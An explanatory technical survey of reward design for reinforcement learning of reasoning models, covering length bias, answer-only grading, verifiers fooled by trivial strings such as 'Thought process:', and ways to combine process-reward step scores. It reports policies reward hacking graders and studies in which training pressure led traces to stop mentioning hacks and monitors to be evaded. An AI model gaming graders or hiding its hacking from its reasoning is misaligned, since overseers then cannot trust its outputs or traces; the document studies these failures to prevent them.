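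Hiding the trace from the grader has been common for some time. For DeepSeek-R1, Guo and colleagues judged helpfulness only on the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning, but they graded safety on the whole output, including the trace. In its late 2024 work on deliberative alignment, OpenAI trained models to reason about written safety rules. It hid the trace from the judge during reinforcement learning because rewarding the trace directly might have encouraged deceptive reasoning.

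The answers that Tu and colleagues collected were only a few words long, though, so their answer-only results don't show how a judge would treat two-page essays. A judge comparing essays is in much the same position as the chat graders discussed earlier, and may prefer the longer one even if it can't see the reasoning.

Suppose a judge compares answers in pairs. If the policy writes 16 answers to a prompt, comparing every answer with every other takes 120 judgments. Placing the answers in a ring and comparing each with its two neighbors takes only 16. In the ring, an answer's reward is the number of comparisons it wins, which can be 0, 1 or 2.

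Suppose that all 16 answers are equally good, eight of them are long, and the judge picks the long answer in 60% of comparisons between a long and a short one. Each neighbor of a long answer has an 8/15 chance of being short, so a long answer wins about 55% of its two comparisons, or 1.11 wins on average, while a short answer averages 0.89. The standard deviation within the group is about 0.7, so a long answer's average advantage in GRPO is roughly +0.15. This effect is small, but it adds up over many updates.

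A grader's bias toward long answers also affects the trace, because GRPO applies an output's advantage to all its tokens, including those the grader never saw. If the policy tends to plan long answers in long traces, a grader that favors long answers will lengthen the traces too. Grading only the answer keeps the grader from reacting to the trace, but training can still change the trace. A developer who sees traces growing therefore can't rule out the grader as a cause just because it doesn't read them. Formulas that adjust scores for length can help reduce the bias in the visible answer.

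### What the reward leaves out

Training tends to weaken behaviors that don't affect the reward. Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026) report an example in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*. Their company, Gnani.AI, trained a model for English and eight Indian languages, and the reinforcement learning used four kinds of task with verifiable rewards. The model got better at mathematics, science and following instructions, but the rewards didn't require it to answer in the language of the request. When asked to extract an answer from a text in an Indian language, it answered in English 91.7% of the time, up from 8.7% before.

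The model could apparently still read the texts. When it did answer in the right script, it was about twice as accurate as before, although those answers may have been to easier questions. In an unreleased experimental version, Raj and colleagues added a reward for using the right language, which restored the habit. That version gained 14.6 points on a set of Indian-language tests but lost 5.4 in English, while the released model gained 5.2 and lost 1.7.

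They saw another side effect in an unreleased study with a generative judge, which they trained for tasks that rules can't check. The judge has 26 billion parameters and beat a model nine times its size on RM-Bench, a benchmark for graders. Training a policy against it still displaced some of the policy's other abilities, so a high benchmark score evidently doesn't predict every effect a grader will have on a policy. Distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's outputs, later restored 81% of the loss and kept most of the gains.

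Answer-only grading ignores the trace, so the trace can drift in any direction that doesn't affect the answers, including towards unsound methods. If the policy often gets a multiple-choice question right by eliminating the options that look odd, the grader rewards those correct answers as much as ones reached by derivation. Training favors derivation only to the extent that it is right more often. The shortcut may fail on new questions that lack the same giveaways, and the developer couldn't have seen this coming from the rewards.

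Traces can also shrink until almost nothing is left, as *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* reported under a plain outcome reward. One would expect this in content moderation, because the answer is a single label and one label is usually far more common than the others. If 90% of posts are acceptable, a policy that always writes "acceptable" without reasoning is right 90% of the time. If careful reasoning would raise that only to 91%, the outcome reward gives the policy little incentive to reason.

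The problem could get worse if, as Han and colleagues calculate, a right-or-wrong reward lengthens outputs only when the correct ones are already longer. On an acceptable post, the immediate replies are all correct, but reasoning at length will occasionally lead the policy to find a violation that isn't there. The wrong outputs are then longer, so the update shortens the trace. Posts that break the rules have the opposite effect, but acceptable posts outnumber them nine to one.

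Whether the loss of the trace matters depends on what the developer wanted it for. If accuracy holds up, a moderation model that answers immediately uses less compute. But if moderators need the reasons to handle appeals, or the model has to apply a new policy that it can't label correctly without reasoning, the short outputs are a failure that answer-only grading can't detect. This problem differs from that of reference-based verifiers that accept almost empty outputs as correct, because here the label is right and the grader is correct to accept it.

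### Keeping the trace honest

Besides length bias and persuasion, another reason to hide the trace from the grader is that rewarding or penalizing it may change what the model writes without changing what it does. Developers can use a trace to discover that a model is cheating or confused, but only if the model writes down what it is doing.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyzes an existing small training run, which didn't feed into any production model, to estimate the effect of training on written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the course of training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the traces, while features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the trace didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

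Google compared this with a similar run from after it had removed the trace from view. In that run, the model's references to hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that direct pressure on the trace caused the drop, though the comparison covers only two runs. Neither run involved length, but the same mechanism would apply to a grader that, for example, penalizes hesitation by marking down traces that contain "wait" or "let me check". The policy could learn to omit those words without becoming more certain of its answers. If the grader rewards thoroughness, the policy could learn to announce checks that it doesn't carry out.

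Hiding the trace from the grader reduces this pressure but doesn't remove it. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that training on outputs alone can still make traces look safer than they are, for two reasons. The policy generalizes from safe-looking answers to safe-looking traces. Safe-looking traces also make safe-looking answers more likely, so training reinforces both.

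A developer can keep the trace out of the reward and still have people or models read it. Google does this with monitors, which are models that read traces for signs of misbehavior. According to the safety report quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google avoids training against its monitors or using their outputs as a training signal, but uses what they find to fix weaknesses in its training environments. This would also suit a developer who worries about right answers reached by invalid methods. A grader could read a sample of the rewarded traces and estimate how many are unsound, and the developer could then remove the questions that allow such shortcuts.

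The grader in such an audit may still be biased by length or misled by a fluent trace, but the policy gets no reward for exploiting it. Some pressure remains if the developer keeps changing the training until the audit shows no problems. This pressure is much weaker than a reward on every output, and thezvi thinks strategies like Google's haven't so far applied enough pressure to seriously damage monitoring.

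## Grading against a known answer

A reference-based verifier has an easier task than the judges in the previous section because it doesn't have to determine whether an answer is true. The developer puts the question, the known answer and the policy's output in the verifier's prompt. The verifier looks for the final answer in the output, decides whether it means the same as the known one, and returns yes or no. (The verifier for MiniMax-M1 gives one of five grades instead.) A program converts yes to a reward of 1 and no to 0.

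In the train-ticket example, the known answer is 8. The verifier should accept "8 euros" and "eight" and reject 6, regardless of the output's style or length. Having a known answer removes much of the guesswork that lets a fluent trace mislead a judge that has no reference answer, but verifiers still sometimes accept outputs that contain no answer.

### A policy that stopped answering

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found this problem when one of their training runs collapsed. They were training a 7-billion-parameter model on 30,000 questions, with Qwen2.5-72B as the verifier. The smaller model's outputs shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 new questions, 94% of its outputs were only the words "Thought Process:", and most of the others were similar openings, such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." The verifier marked about 90% of these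 outputs correct.

To measure how common the problem was, they wrote ten trivial responses and submitted each as the answer to every question in five test sets. Four were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The other six were "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", "Solution", and the word for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. The prompt for general-purpose judges required a "no" if a solution was unclear or incomplete, so every "yes" was a false positive. The table gives the average false positive rate across the ten responses and the highest rate for any one response on any test set.

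| Judge | Mixed subjects | NaturalReasoning | GSM8K | MATH | AIME 1983–2024 | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 66.2 | 76.6 | 83.4 | 87.7 | 89.1 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4 | 62.3 | 87.6 | 78.7 | 54.0 | 90.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0 | 15.2 | 12.8 | 22.1 | 3.9 | 31.0 |
| GPT-4o | 10.4 | 20.2 | 21.5 | 17.5 | 3.6 | 53.6 |
| o1 | 0.9 | 4.8 | 17.6 | 6.3 | 0.4 | 37.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 4.7 | 25.6 | 28.2 | 57.7 |
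| Omni-Judge (trained verifier) | 19.6 | 16.1 | 8.5 | 23.4 | 3.7 | 54.1 |
| General-Verifier (trained verifier) | 4.6 | 6.1 | 9.4 | 13.8 | 14.7 | 87.0 |

These averages combine very different acceptance rates for individual responses. General-Verifier, the small model from *General-Reasoner*, never accepted a full stop on the AIME questions but accepted "Thought process:" on 87% of them. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted a blank space on 58% of the MATH questions. An audit that tried only two or three responses could easily miss the one that a policy later exploits.

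Blocking the ten strings wouldn't help much either. Zhao and colleagues searched a large collection of sentences for ones with similar meanings, and GPT-4o accepted several of them just as readily. For example, it accepted "Let's do this step by step." on half the GSM8K questions.

### Why the question makes things worse

Larger judges didn't reliably produce fewer false positives. In the Qwen2.5 family, the smallest model had the fewest, but its verdicts on ordinary answers had little agreement with GPT-4o's. False positives rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

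Zhao and colleagues suggest that the largest models solve the question themselves, which they occasionally saw Claude Sonnet 4 do. It compared its own answer with the known answer and returned "yes" because the two matched, without using the policy's output. If this is the cause, removing the question from the prompt should help, since the judge then has nothing to solve. They tested this with Qwen2.5-72B. In a separate test, they asked the judge to reason in writing before its verdict and took the majority of five verdicts.

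| Test set | Standard prompt | Reasoning and majority vote | Question removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed subjects | 51.4% | 5.3% | 4.9% |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3% | 34.5% | 50.1% |
| GSM8K | 87.6% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| MATH | 78.7% | 81.0% | 2.8% |
| AIME 1983–2024 | 54.0% | 38.1% | 0.0% |

Removing the question nearly eliminated the false positives in mathematics. It helped much less on NaturalReasoning, where a judge often needs the question to tell whether two differently worded answers agree.

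This result may also explain an apparently contradictory finding by Huang and colleagues, who tried 13 kinds of trivial output on the same Qwen2.5-72B and fooled it only 1.2% of the time on average. In their prompt for untrained judges, they left out the question but also told the judge to reject nonsensical strings, so the missing question may not account for the whole difference.

Reasoning and majority voting gave mixed results. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, they raised the overall false positive rate from 12.6% to 40.4%. Zhao and colleagues introduced both at once, so their separate effects are unknown. A majority vote can't correct an error that most of the votes share. Using different judges helps less than one would hope, because their errors overlap. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites an estimate that nine frontier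 judges are worth about two independent votes.

### Training a verifier to reject fragments

To fix this, Zhao and colleagues trained the verifier on outputs that begin a solution and then stop. They started from an existing set of 160,000 examples, each with a question, a known answer, an output and a verdict. They sampled 20,000 examples, had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution to each question, kept only the first sentence, and labelled it as incorrect. In a typical fragment, GPT-4o-mini writes that to solve the problem, we need to find the sets A and B and then their intersection. None of the ten test strings appeared among the fragments.

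| Verifier (all based on Qwen2.5-7B) | Average false positives | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Trained on the 160,000 examples | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Trained on those plus 20,000 fragments | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Most of the improvement came from the ordinary examples, and the fragments removed most of the remaining errors. The fragments didn't make the verifier much stricter with real answers. Its agreement with human verdicts, corrected for chance, was 0.90, compared with 0.91 without the fragments. A 32-billion-parameter version was also hard to fool, with an average false positive rate of 0.8%.

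But Zhao and colleagues didn't train a policy against the new verifiers, and a policy can try far more than ten strings. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that tested a similar remedy in training. The researchers searched for strings that fooled the judge and trained it to reject them. Without this remedy, five of ten runs on MATH collapsed, mostly to empty outputs. Retraining the judge cut average false positives per run from 655 to 42, and none of the five collapsed runs did so again. But a new search still found strings that the retrained judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

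### Rules and models as the source of reward

Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based verifiers mostly err by rejecting right answers, while model verifiers mostly err by accepting wrong ones. On one set of 500 mathematics problems, a rule-based verifier rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A model verifier rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

Huang and colleagues built a hybrid grader that applies a rule first and sends only the rejected outputs to a small model. They trained the same policy with different graders and compared its average scores on six mathematics benchmarks. The policy scored 55.0 when trained with the rule alone and 57.3 with a hybrid that used an untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model.

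Next, they trained that small model to be a better verifier. On outputs the rule had rejected, it now recognised 62% of the right answers, up from 49%, and its yes verdicts were more often correct. The policy trained with this verifier still peaked at only 55.6. Around step 450, the verifier's reward jumped well above what GPT-4o would have given the same outputs, and the policy's accuracy later collapsed. The policy had learned to write either a single character, such as "{", or long stretches of gibberish. Running the rule first did not prevent this, because the rule correctly rejected these outputs but then passed them to the small model, which accepted them.

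xVerify-3B, a verifier trained to return its verdict directly, held up much better. Its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout the run. Huang and colleagues think this is partly because it writes no reasoning that a strange output could steer, and partly because training on plain verdicts teaches a model to ignore surface features. The second reason is probably more important. The general-purpose judges in Zhao and colleagues' main test also answered yes or no immediately, and several accepted most of the trivial responses.

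### Which exploit the policy finds

A verifier can have a serious weakness that the policy never exploits. The untrained model in Huang and colleagues' hybrid accepted many trivial strings when they tested it directly, but the policy didn't take advantage of this. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, offer an explanation. A policy can only learn an exploit that it sometimes writes by chance, so the expected number of rewards for an exploit at each training step is

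number of outputs × share of outputs that use the exploit × share of those that the verifier accepts

With 256 outputs per step, a string that appears in 2% of outputs and gets accepted 60% of the time earns about 3.1 rewards per step. A string that appears in 1% of outputs and gets accepted 90% of the time earns about 2.3. The policy should find the first string sooner, even though the verifier accepts the second at a higher rate.

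Lyu and colleagues tested this in 36 training runs with seven verifiers and 14 kinds of trivial response. The policy exploited the verifier in 12 runs. In all 12, the first exploit was the one with the highest expected number of rewards at the start, but it had the highest acceptance rate in only six. The policy never learned an exploit with fewer than 1.92 expected rewards per step. In four further runs, they blocked one string with a rule, and the policy exploited another.

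The GRPO formula explains why exploits increased sharply only on hard questions. Suppose one of eight outputs consists only of "Thought process:" and the verifier accepts it. If the other seven are wrong, it receives the only reward in the group and gets an advantage of +2.65. If six of the others are right, it gets +0.38. Each exploit therefore gets a larger advantage when the policy starts to fail more often, perhaps because the developer has added harder problems.

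Lyu and colleagues had to make exploits artificially common by planting exploit strings in the policy's earlier training. Of 174,760 outputs from the original policy, only 19 used any of the 14 kinds of exploit, and training runs that started from a policy without planted strings showed no exploitation within 300 steps. The results show which exploit a policy is likely to find first, but they give little evidence of how often an ordinary training run goes wrong. The policy was small, with 1.5 billion parameters.

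False positives do much less damage if no single output works on many questions. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained models to program, rewarding them with either a weak set of about three tests per task or a strict set of about 105. The weak tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points by accepting programs that the strict tests rejected. But the two groups of models finished only 0.2 points apart on new tasks, and the false positives didn't become more common over 400 steps. A wrong program that passes the tests for one task is usually useless for the next, whereas "Thought process:" can be submitted to any question. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) varies how many questions accept the same wrong string while keeping the overall rate of false positives fixed. It finds that this overlap between questions can both suppress and amplify reward hacking.

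### Exploits can be short or long

Zhao and colleagues saw the policy collapse toward shorter text, the opposite of what a developer worried about length bias would expect. This happened because the policy moves toward whatever the verifier wrongly accepts. A rule against long outputs wouldn't have prevented the collapse, because "Thought process:" is within any reasonable limit. A length penalty could even have accelerated it by rewarding those two words more than a full solution.

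A minimum length would have ruled out these outputs, but not the long gibberish that also fooled the verifier in Huang and colleagues' run. The exploit in *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, was more elaborate. The verifier compared an agent's actions with a set of correct ones. During training, the agent learned to put strings of increasingly complex code into its actions, and the judge inside the verifier began to accept wrong actions. The researchers stopped this by adding a check on the style of the output.

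None of these experiments measures length bias as defined earlier. A colon isn't a shortened solution, and all ten of Zhao and colleagues' strings were short, so their study can't show whether the judges would have accepted a long wrong solution more often. It does show that a verifier given the right answer can still respond to something else in the output.

### Extracted answers and full responses

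The developer also has to decide how much of the output the verifier reads. A program can extract the final answer, usually from a box that the policy has been told to put it in, and pass only that to the verifier. Extraction hides the trace and makes it easy to reject any output without a boxed answer. That check would have stopped the bare "Thought process:", although a policy could learn to put the same words in the box.

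*VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared grading from the extracted answer with grading from the full response, using 3,989 responses to hard questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. The responses averaged 4,553 tokens. The best trained verifier, xVerify-9B, judged 89.1% of them correctly from the extracted answer and 91.0% from the full response, so the thousands of extra tokens did not lower its accuracy on average and may have raised it slightly. The choice of arrangement mattered more for general-purpose judges. They did poorly with only the extracted answer and a limit of eight tokens for the verdict, and much better with more context and more room to write.

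A full response may help because an extracted answer can be hard to interpret alone. If the box contains "2k", the verifier may need to know what k stands for. But the benchmark doesn't test whether longer responses get more favorable verdicts. One model wrote all the responses, none was a deliberate exploit, and Li and colleagues didn't compare longer and shorter versions of the same response. A developer who gives the verifier the full response still has to check for length bias.

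Full responses can also fail in ways that a yes-or-no verdict handles badly, such as stopping abruptly or repeating the same text. *CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives these outputs a third label, "invalid". GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were much worse at recognising invalid outputs than at telling right answers from wrong ones, and often missed repeated or truncated text. The team considers such outputs especially prone to reward hacking. They also trained their verifier on responses with part of the reasoning removed. Policies trained on the verifier's rewards did better on mathematics benchmarks than those trained on rule-based rewards.

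### Verifiers in 2026

Newer verifiers are harder to fool with the known strings. Lyu and colleagues tested Qwen3.6-35B, an open model from 2026, with one string from each of their 14 kinds, and it accepted essentially only one. An older and much smaller verifier, the half-billion-parameter xVerify from 2025, accepted each string on at most 0.4% of questions, and no policy exploited it.

High accuracy on ordinary answers is weaker evidence. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the correct verdict on 95% of 168 difficult cases. This suggests that it can recognise equivalent answers, but doesn't show how it would grade a colon submitted as an answer. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, the verifier that Huang and colleagues had trained was more accurate than the model it came from (97.9% against 93.3%), but policies exploited the trained verifier in all three runs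 on hard questions and the original model in only one.

A stronger grader seems to help when there is no single known answer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies on medical questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B to grade answers against written criteria. On a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weaker grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the stronger grader was still improving at the end.

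It is less clear whether 2026 verifiers would withstand a policy trained against them. Lyu and colleagues took their 14 kinds of test string from the two 2025 studies, so newer models may have learned to reject these without becoming robust in general. The evidence is also narrow, because 44 of the 46 policy-training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey used a Qwen model. Policies from other model families may find different exploits.

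## Combining the scores of individual steps

A developer who trains with a process reward model has to turn its step scores into a reward. Reinforcement learning normally adds the scores up, which can favor longer traces even when the grader judges each step accurately.

Suppose the grader scores steps from 0 to 1 and gives 0.9 to each of five sound steps. The sum is 4.5. The policy then adds ten filler steps, such as "Let us continue." The grader recognizes them as poor and gives each one 0.2, which raises the sum to 6.5. No single score is unreasonable, but the padded trace wins by 2 points. (Some graders also score a longer version of the same step higher, which is a separate problem.)

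There are several alternatives to the sum. *VersaPRM* (2025), which trains a process reward model for many subjects, uses the lowest step score, the last one or the average. Two other rules come from research on training:

- Clipping subtracts a threshold from each score and replaces any positive result with zero, so a step can lose reward but never earn it.
- The difference rule gives each step its own score minus the next step's score. The last step gets nothing, because the reward for a correct answer covers it, and the step before it keeps its full score.

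The table applies these rules to the five sound steps alone, and then to the same five steps followed by ten filler steps. The last column gives the results if the grader gives each filler step a high score of 0.95.

| Rule | Five sound steps | With filler scored 0.2 | With filler scored 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4.5 | 6.5 | 14.0 |
| Minimum | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Clipping at 0.5, then sum | 0 | −3.0 | 0 |
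| Differences, then sum | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.93 |
| Last step | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.95 |
| Product | 0.59 | about 0 | 0.35 |

The minimum and clipping penalize filler that the grader scores low, while the difference rule leaves the total unchanged. When the filler scores 0.95, none of the three rules rewards or penalizes adding it, so they don't train a policy to stop restating its steps. The product does penalize this filler, but it would also penalize ten useful steps with the same scores.

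### Step rewards that lowered accuracy

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration of the problem in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2-1.5B to solve mathematics problems, using a reward for a correct final answer plus the sum of the step scores. The outputs got longer, the number of steps rose sharply, and accuracy fell.

In one example, the problem was to find the tenth term of a sequence. The policy wrote steps such as "Understand pattern." and "Solve.", which scored 0.98 and 0.93 although they contained no mathematics. Later steps were single words or emojis and scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The step scores totaled 146.42. No step can score more than 1, so the trace must have had at least 147 steps.

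The way Gao and colleagues labeled the grader's training data may explain the high scores for empty headings. A larger model wrote eight continuations from each step, and the step counted as correct if any continuation reached the right answer. An empty heading doesn't stop a capable model from finishing the problem, so it would usually count as correct.

The next table shows accuracy on the MATH test set. "Greedy" means the model always chose its most likely next token, and "sampled" means it chose at random according to its probabilities.

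| Reward | Greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| Correct answer only | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| Plus a learned score for the whole output | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| Plus summed step scores | 11.2% | 14.7% |
| Plus clipped step scores | 30.3% | 28.4% |
| Plus differences between step scores | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| Plus clipping, then differences | 31.4% | 28.2% |

The figures for summed scores come from the first of five passes through the training data, because performance got worse after that. Standardizing the step scores only delayed the decline, and greedy accuracy fell from 29.7% after two passes to 12.4% after five.

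### What clipping and differences achieve

Gao and colleagues call their remedies Clip and Delta. For a trace with K steps, where s(k) is the grader's score for step k and η is the threshold, the rewards are

Clip: r(k) = min(s(k) − η, 0)

Delta: r(k) = s(k) − s(k+1) for steps before K−1, r(K−1) = s(K−1), and r(K) = 0

Under Delta, the rewards from step k onward add up to s(k) because the later scores cancel. The total for the whole trace is therefore the score of its first step, however many steps follow. The training algorithm, PPO, credits each step with the rewards from that step onward. Under Delta, an early step therefore gets credit only for its own score, whereas under a plain sum it also gets credit for all the filler after it.

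Delta still leaves a small incentive to delay ending the trace. A step that ends the trace gets no step reward, while a filler step that continues it gets credit for its own score, perhaps 0.2. If the developer applies Clip first, no step score is above zero and the incentive disappears. This could be one reason combining the two gave the best greedy accuracy, though the lead over Delta alone was under one percentage point.

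Two better-known remedies worked less well on artificially padded solutions. Dividing the scores by the number of steps could still favor a solution that repeated its last sentence many times. This is consistent with the first table, where high-scoring filler raises the average from 0.90 to 0.93. With a fixed penalty per step, several kinds of repetition still raised the score.

Clip and Delta are better at preventing damage than at raising accuracy. Across six models, adding the combined step rewards to the correctness reward changed greedy accuracy on MATH by between −0.4 and +0.9 points. The gains in sampled accuracy were somewhat larger. A developer who can check final answers should therefore expect little extra accuracy from step scores of this kind.

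### Using the worst step

Developers who use a process reward model to choose among finished answers often rank each answer by its lowest-scoring step. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) applies this rule to training with a method called PURE. Each step up to and including the lowest-scoring one receives that score as its credit, and later steps receive none.

Suppose four steps score 0.8, 0.7, −0.6 and 0.5, with a mistake in the third. Before any baseline is subtracted, the two rules assign this credit:

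| Step | Score | Credit from the sum | Credit from the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.4 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| 3 (mistake) | −0.6 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The sum reinforces the opening steps of a failed solution and barely discourages the mistake. In practice, PURE uses a smooth version of the minimum, which multiplies each score by a weight proportional to exp(−score / 0.1). In this example, the third step gets nearly all the weight.

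Cheng and colleagues compared the rules on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Both runs with summed scores collapsed at step 25, including one that also used known answers for some of the problems. By step 80, their average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks had dropped to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. With the minimum, training on process rewards alone reached 49.3%, slightly above the 48.3% from training on rewards for correct answers. It also took about a third as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on one benchmark.

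But that run failed too, at step 270. The process reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The same thing happened in every experiment that relied on process rewards alone.

### Three failures, two of them toward fewer steps

Summing the step scores led the policy to plan without solving. When asked to evaluate a trigonometric expression, it wrote seven steps, each with a heading, about which identities to use and never calculated anything. The grader had given planning steps high scores and wrong calculations low ones, so the policy avoided calculating.

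Another failure came from the baseline, the average that the training algorithm subtracts from a reward. In one version, Cheng and colleagues subtracted the average step reward of the other outputs from every step, so when two outputs had the same total reward, the one with more steps lost more. The program split traces into steps at blank lines, so the policy stopped writing them and put its whole solution into one step, though the text was still long. Subtracting the baseline per token instead of per step fixed this.

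The failure at training step 270 was more extreme. The policy wrote "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or nothing at all. The grader gave these outputs high scores because it processes text from left to right, so its score for a step cannot depend on whether anything follows. Taking the minimum of the step scores does not prevent this, since a polite remark contains no bad step. The result resembled the earlier collapse to "Thought process:".

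When 800 of the roughly 8,000 training problems had known answers, training stayed stable and average accuracy rose from 49.3% to 53.3%. Almost all of that rise came from one set of 40 competition problems, where accuracy went from 60.0% to 82.5%. The average on the other four benchmarks improved by only about 0.6 points. The two other base models also gained, by 2 and 3 points, so the benefit is probably real but smaller than 4 points.

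Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, found that the choice of grader also affects how soon such failures appear. They trained one grader on human labels for each step and another without any labels, using a language model's own probabilities to locate the first error. Policies quickly exploited the grader trained on human labels. They also exploited the other grader, but less often and less severely.

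### Filler that the grader likes

A pattern like the one in the last column of the first table also appeared in training. Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the process rewards in a run that combined the minimum step score with known answers. Until training step 360, the wrong outputs were longer and more repetitive than the correct ones, and training was stable. Then long, highly repetitive outputs with correct answers began to appear. The answer checker accepted them, and the process reward model didn't penalize the repetition because its training data contained no similar examples. Training collapsed at step 365.

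Giving zero reward to any correct output that repeated itself helped little, because the program checked for repeated strings and the policy learned to repeat itself in near-synonyms.

Policies can also exploit summed scores when there is no process reward model. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), the model in training was a grader that wrote critiques. Its reward at first depended on how many of the points in a human critique it covered. An extra point could never lower that score, so the model wrote far too many. The researchers switched to a measure that also penalizes irrelevant points. Late in training, the model repeated the same critiques, and its process reward rose while its reward for correct verdicts fell. The researchers then instructed the judge comparing the critiques to check for repeated arguments first.

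### Rewarding progress instead of quality

How to combine step scores depends on what they mean. If a score is the probability that the step is correct, *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) considers the product or the minimum generally acceptable. But a score can also estimate the chance of eventually reaching the right answer, as with graders trained on sampled continuations. Multiplying such scores makes little sense because they depend on one another, and the last one already reflects the whole trace. In the paper's tests of picking the best of several answers, the last score worked better for these graders, while the product and minimum worked better for graders trained on human or model judgments of each step.

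When a step's score estimates the chance of success, training can reward each step for how much it raises that chance. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) does this with potential-based reward shaping, a technique from 1999. If the chance goes from 0.3 to 0.5 to 0.9, the two steps earn 0.2 and 0.4. Ten further steps that leave it at 0.9 earn nothing. The total is always the final value minus the starting one, so a longer route to the same value doesn't increase the total. Delta subtracts the next score from the current one, so its total depends on the first step instead of the last.

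*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) is stricter. It measures the log-probability that the policy assigns to the known answer after each step, and credits a step only for raising this above its previous best. If the value starts at −4 and then goes to −3, −3.5, −3 and −1, the four steps get credits of 1, 0, 0 and 2. The third step gets no credit because it only recovers what the second one lost. The method splits traces into steps by token count, so a policy can't change its number of steps by moving line breaks. It needs a known answer, so it can't be used for proofs and essays.

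A reward for progress still neither favors nor penalizes harmless filler. *SHAPE* (2026) somewhat discourages length by combining progress rewards with a discount that depends on length, and reports higher accuracy with far fewer tokens.

Developers who include brevity in the reward face the reverse problem, because adding the scores can rank a short, poor trace above a better one. Suppose one trace scores 0.2 for useful reasoning and 1.0 for brevity, and another scores 0.8 and 0.3. Adding gives 1.2 and 1.1, so the poor trace ranks higher. Multiplying gives 0.20 and 0.24, so the better trace does. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) multiplies for this reason. It also keeps each penalty factor for low-value steps above zero, so that no single type of flaw can reduce the reward to zero.

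### Choosing among finished traces

The combining rule also matters in best-of-N selection, where multiplying step scores favors traces with fewer steps. Five steps scored 0.9 each have a product of 0.59. Deleting one step, even an essential one, raises the product to 0.66. The geometric mean, which takes the fifth root of the first product and the fourth root of the second, stays at 0.9.

*StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) tested how often this changes the selected trace. From a set of 32 solutions to each problem, Zheng removed one step from a solution, put the edited version in the set and had the grader score it again. Across seven graders and two mathematics benchmarks, the selection changed about 10 percentage points more often with the product than with the geometric mean. The difference was small for the Qwen grader, whose developers document using the product. On grade-school problems,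 the selection changed in 12 of 397 cases with the product and 7 with the geometric mean.

The rule had little effect on whether the selected answer was correct. With the Qwen grader and unedited solutions, both rules selected the correct answer for 447 of 500 grade-school problems. On harder problems, the product selected the correct answer for 372 and the geometric mean for 369. Yet the two rules selected different traces for 121 of the grade-school problems and 216 of the harder ones. A developer who needs only the answer could use either rule, but the choice matters more if the developer shows users the reasoning or trains on the selected traces.

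### Credit up to the first mistake

Cliff, the method in which Han and colleagues have a judge find the first wrong sentence, avoids combining step scores at all. In a failed trace, the text before the mistake gets a better advantage than the text after it. Each token's advantage is one of three values:

- A⁺ − b in a correct output
- λA⁺ − b in a wrong output, before the first mistake
- A⁻ − b in a wrong output, from the first mistake onward

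A⁺ and A⁻ are the usual GRPO advantages for correct and wrong outputs, and b makes the average over all tokens zero. The setting λ controls how much credit a sound beginning gets. Too much would encourage padding, because a policy that is likely to fail could get more credit by delaying its mistake.

Suppose a group has one correct and one wrong output, each 1,000 tokens long, with the mistake halfway through the wrong one. A⁺ is 1 and A⁻ is −1. Suppose we then insert 500 tokens of harmless padding before the mistake.

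| | Total advantage of the wrong output | After padding |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | −750 | −800 |
| λ = 1 | −500 | −400 |

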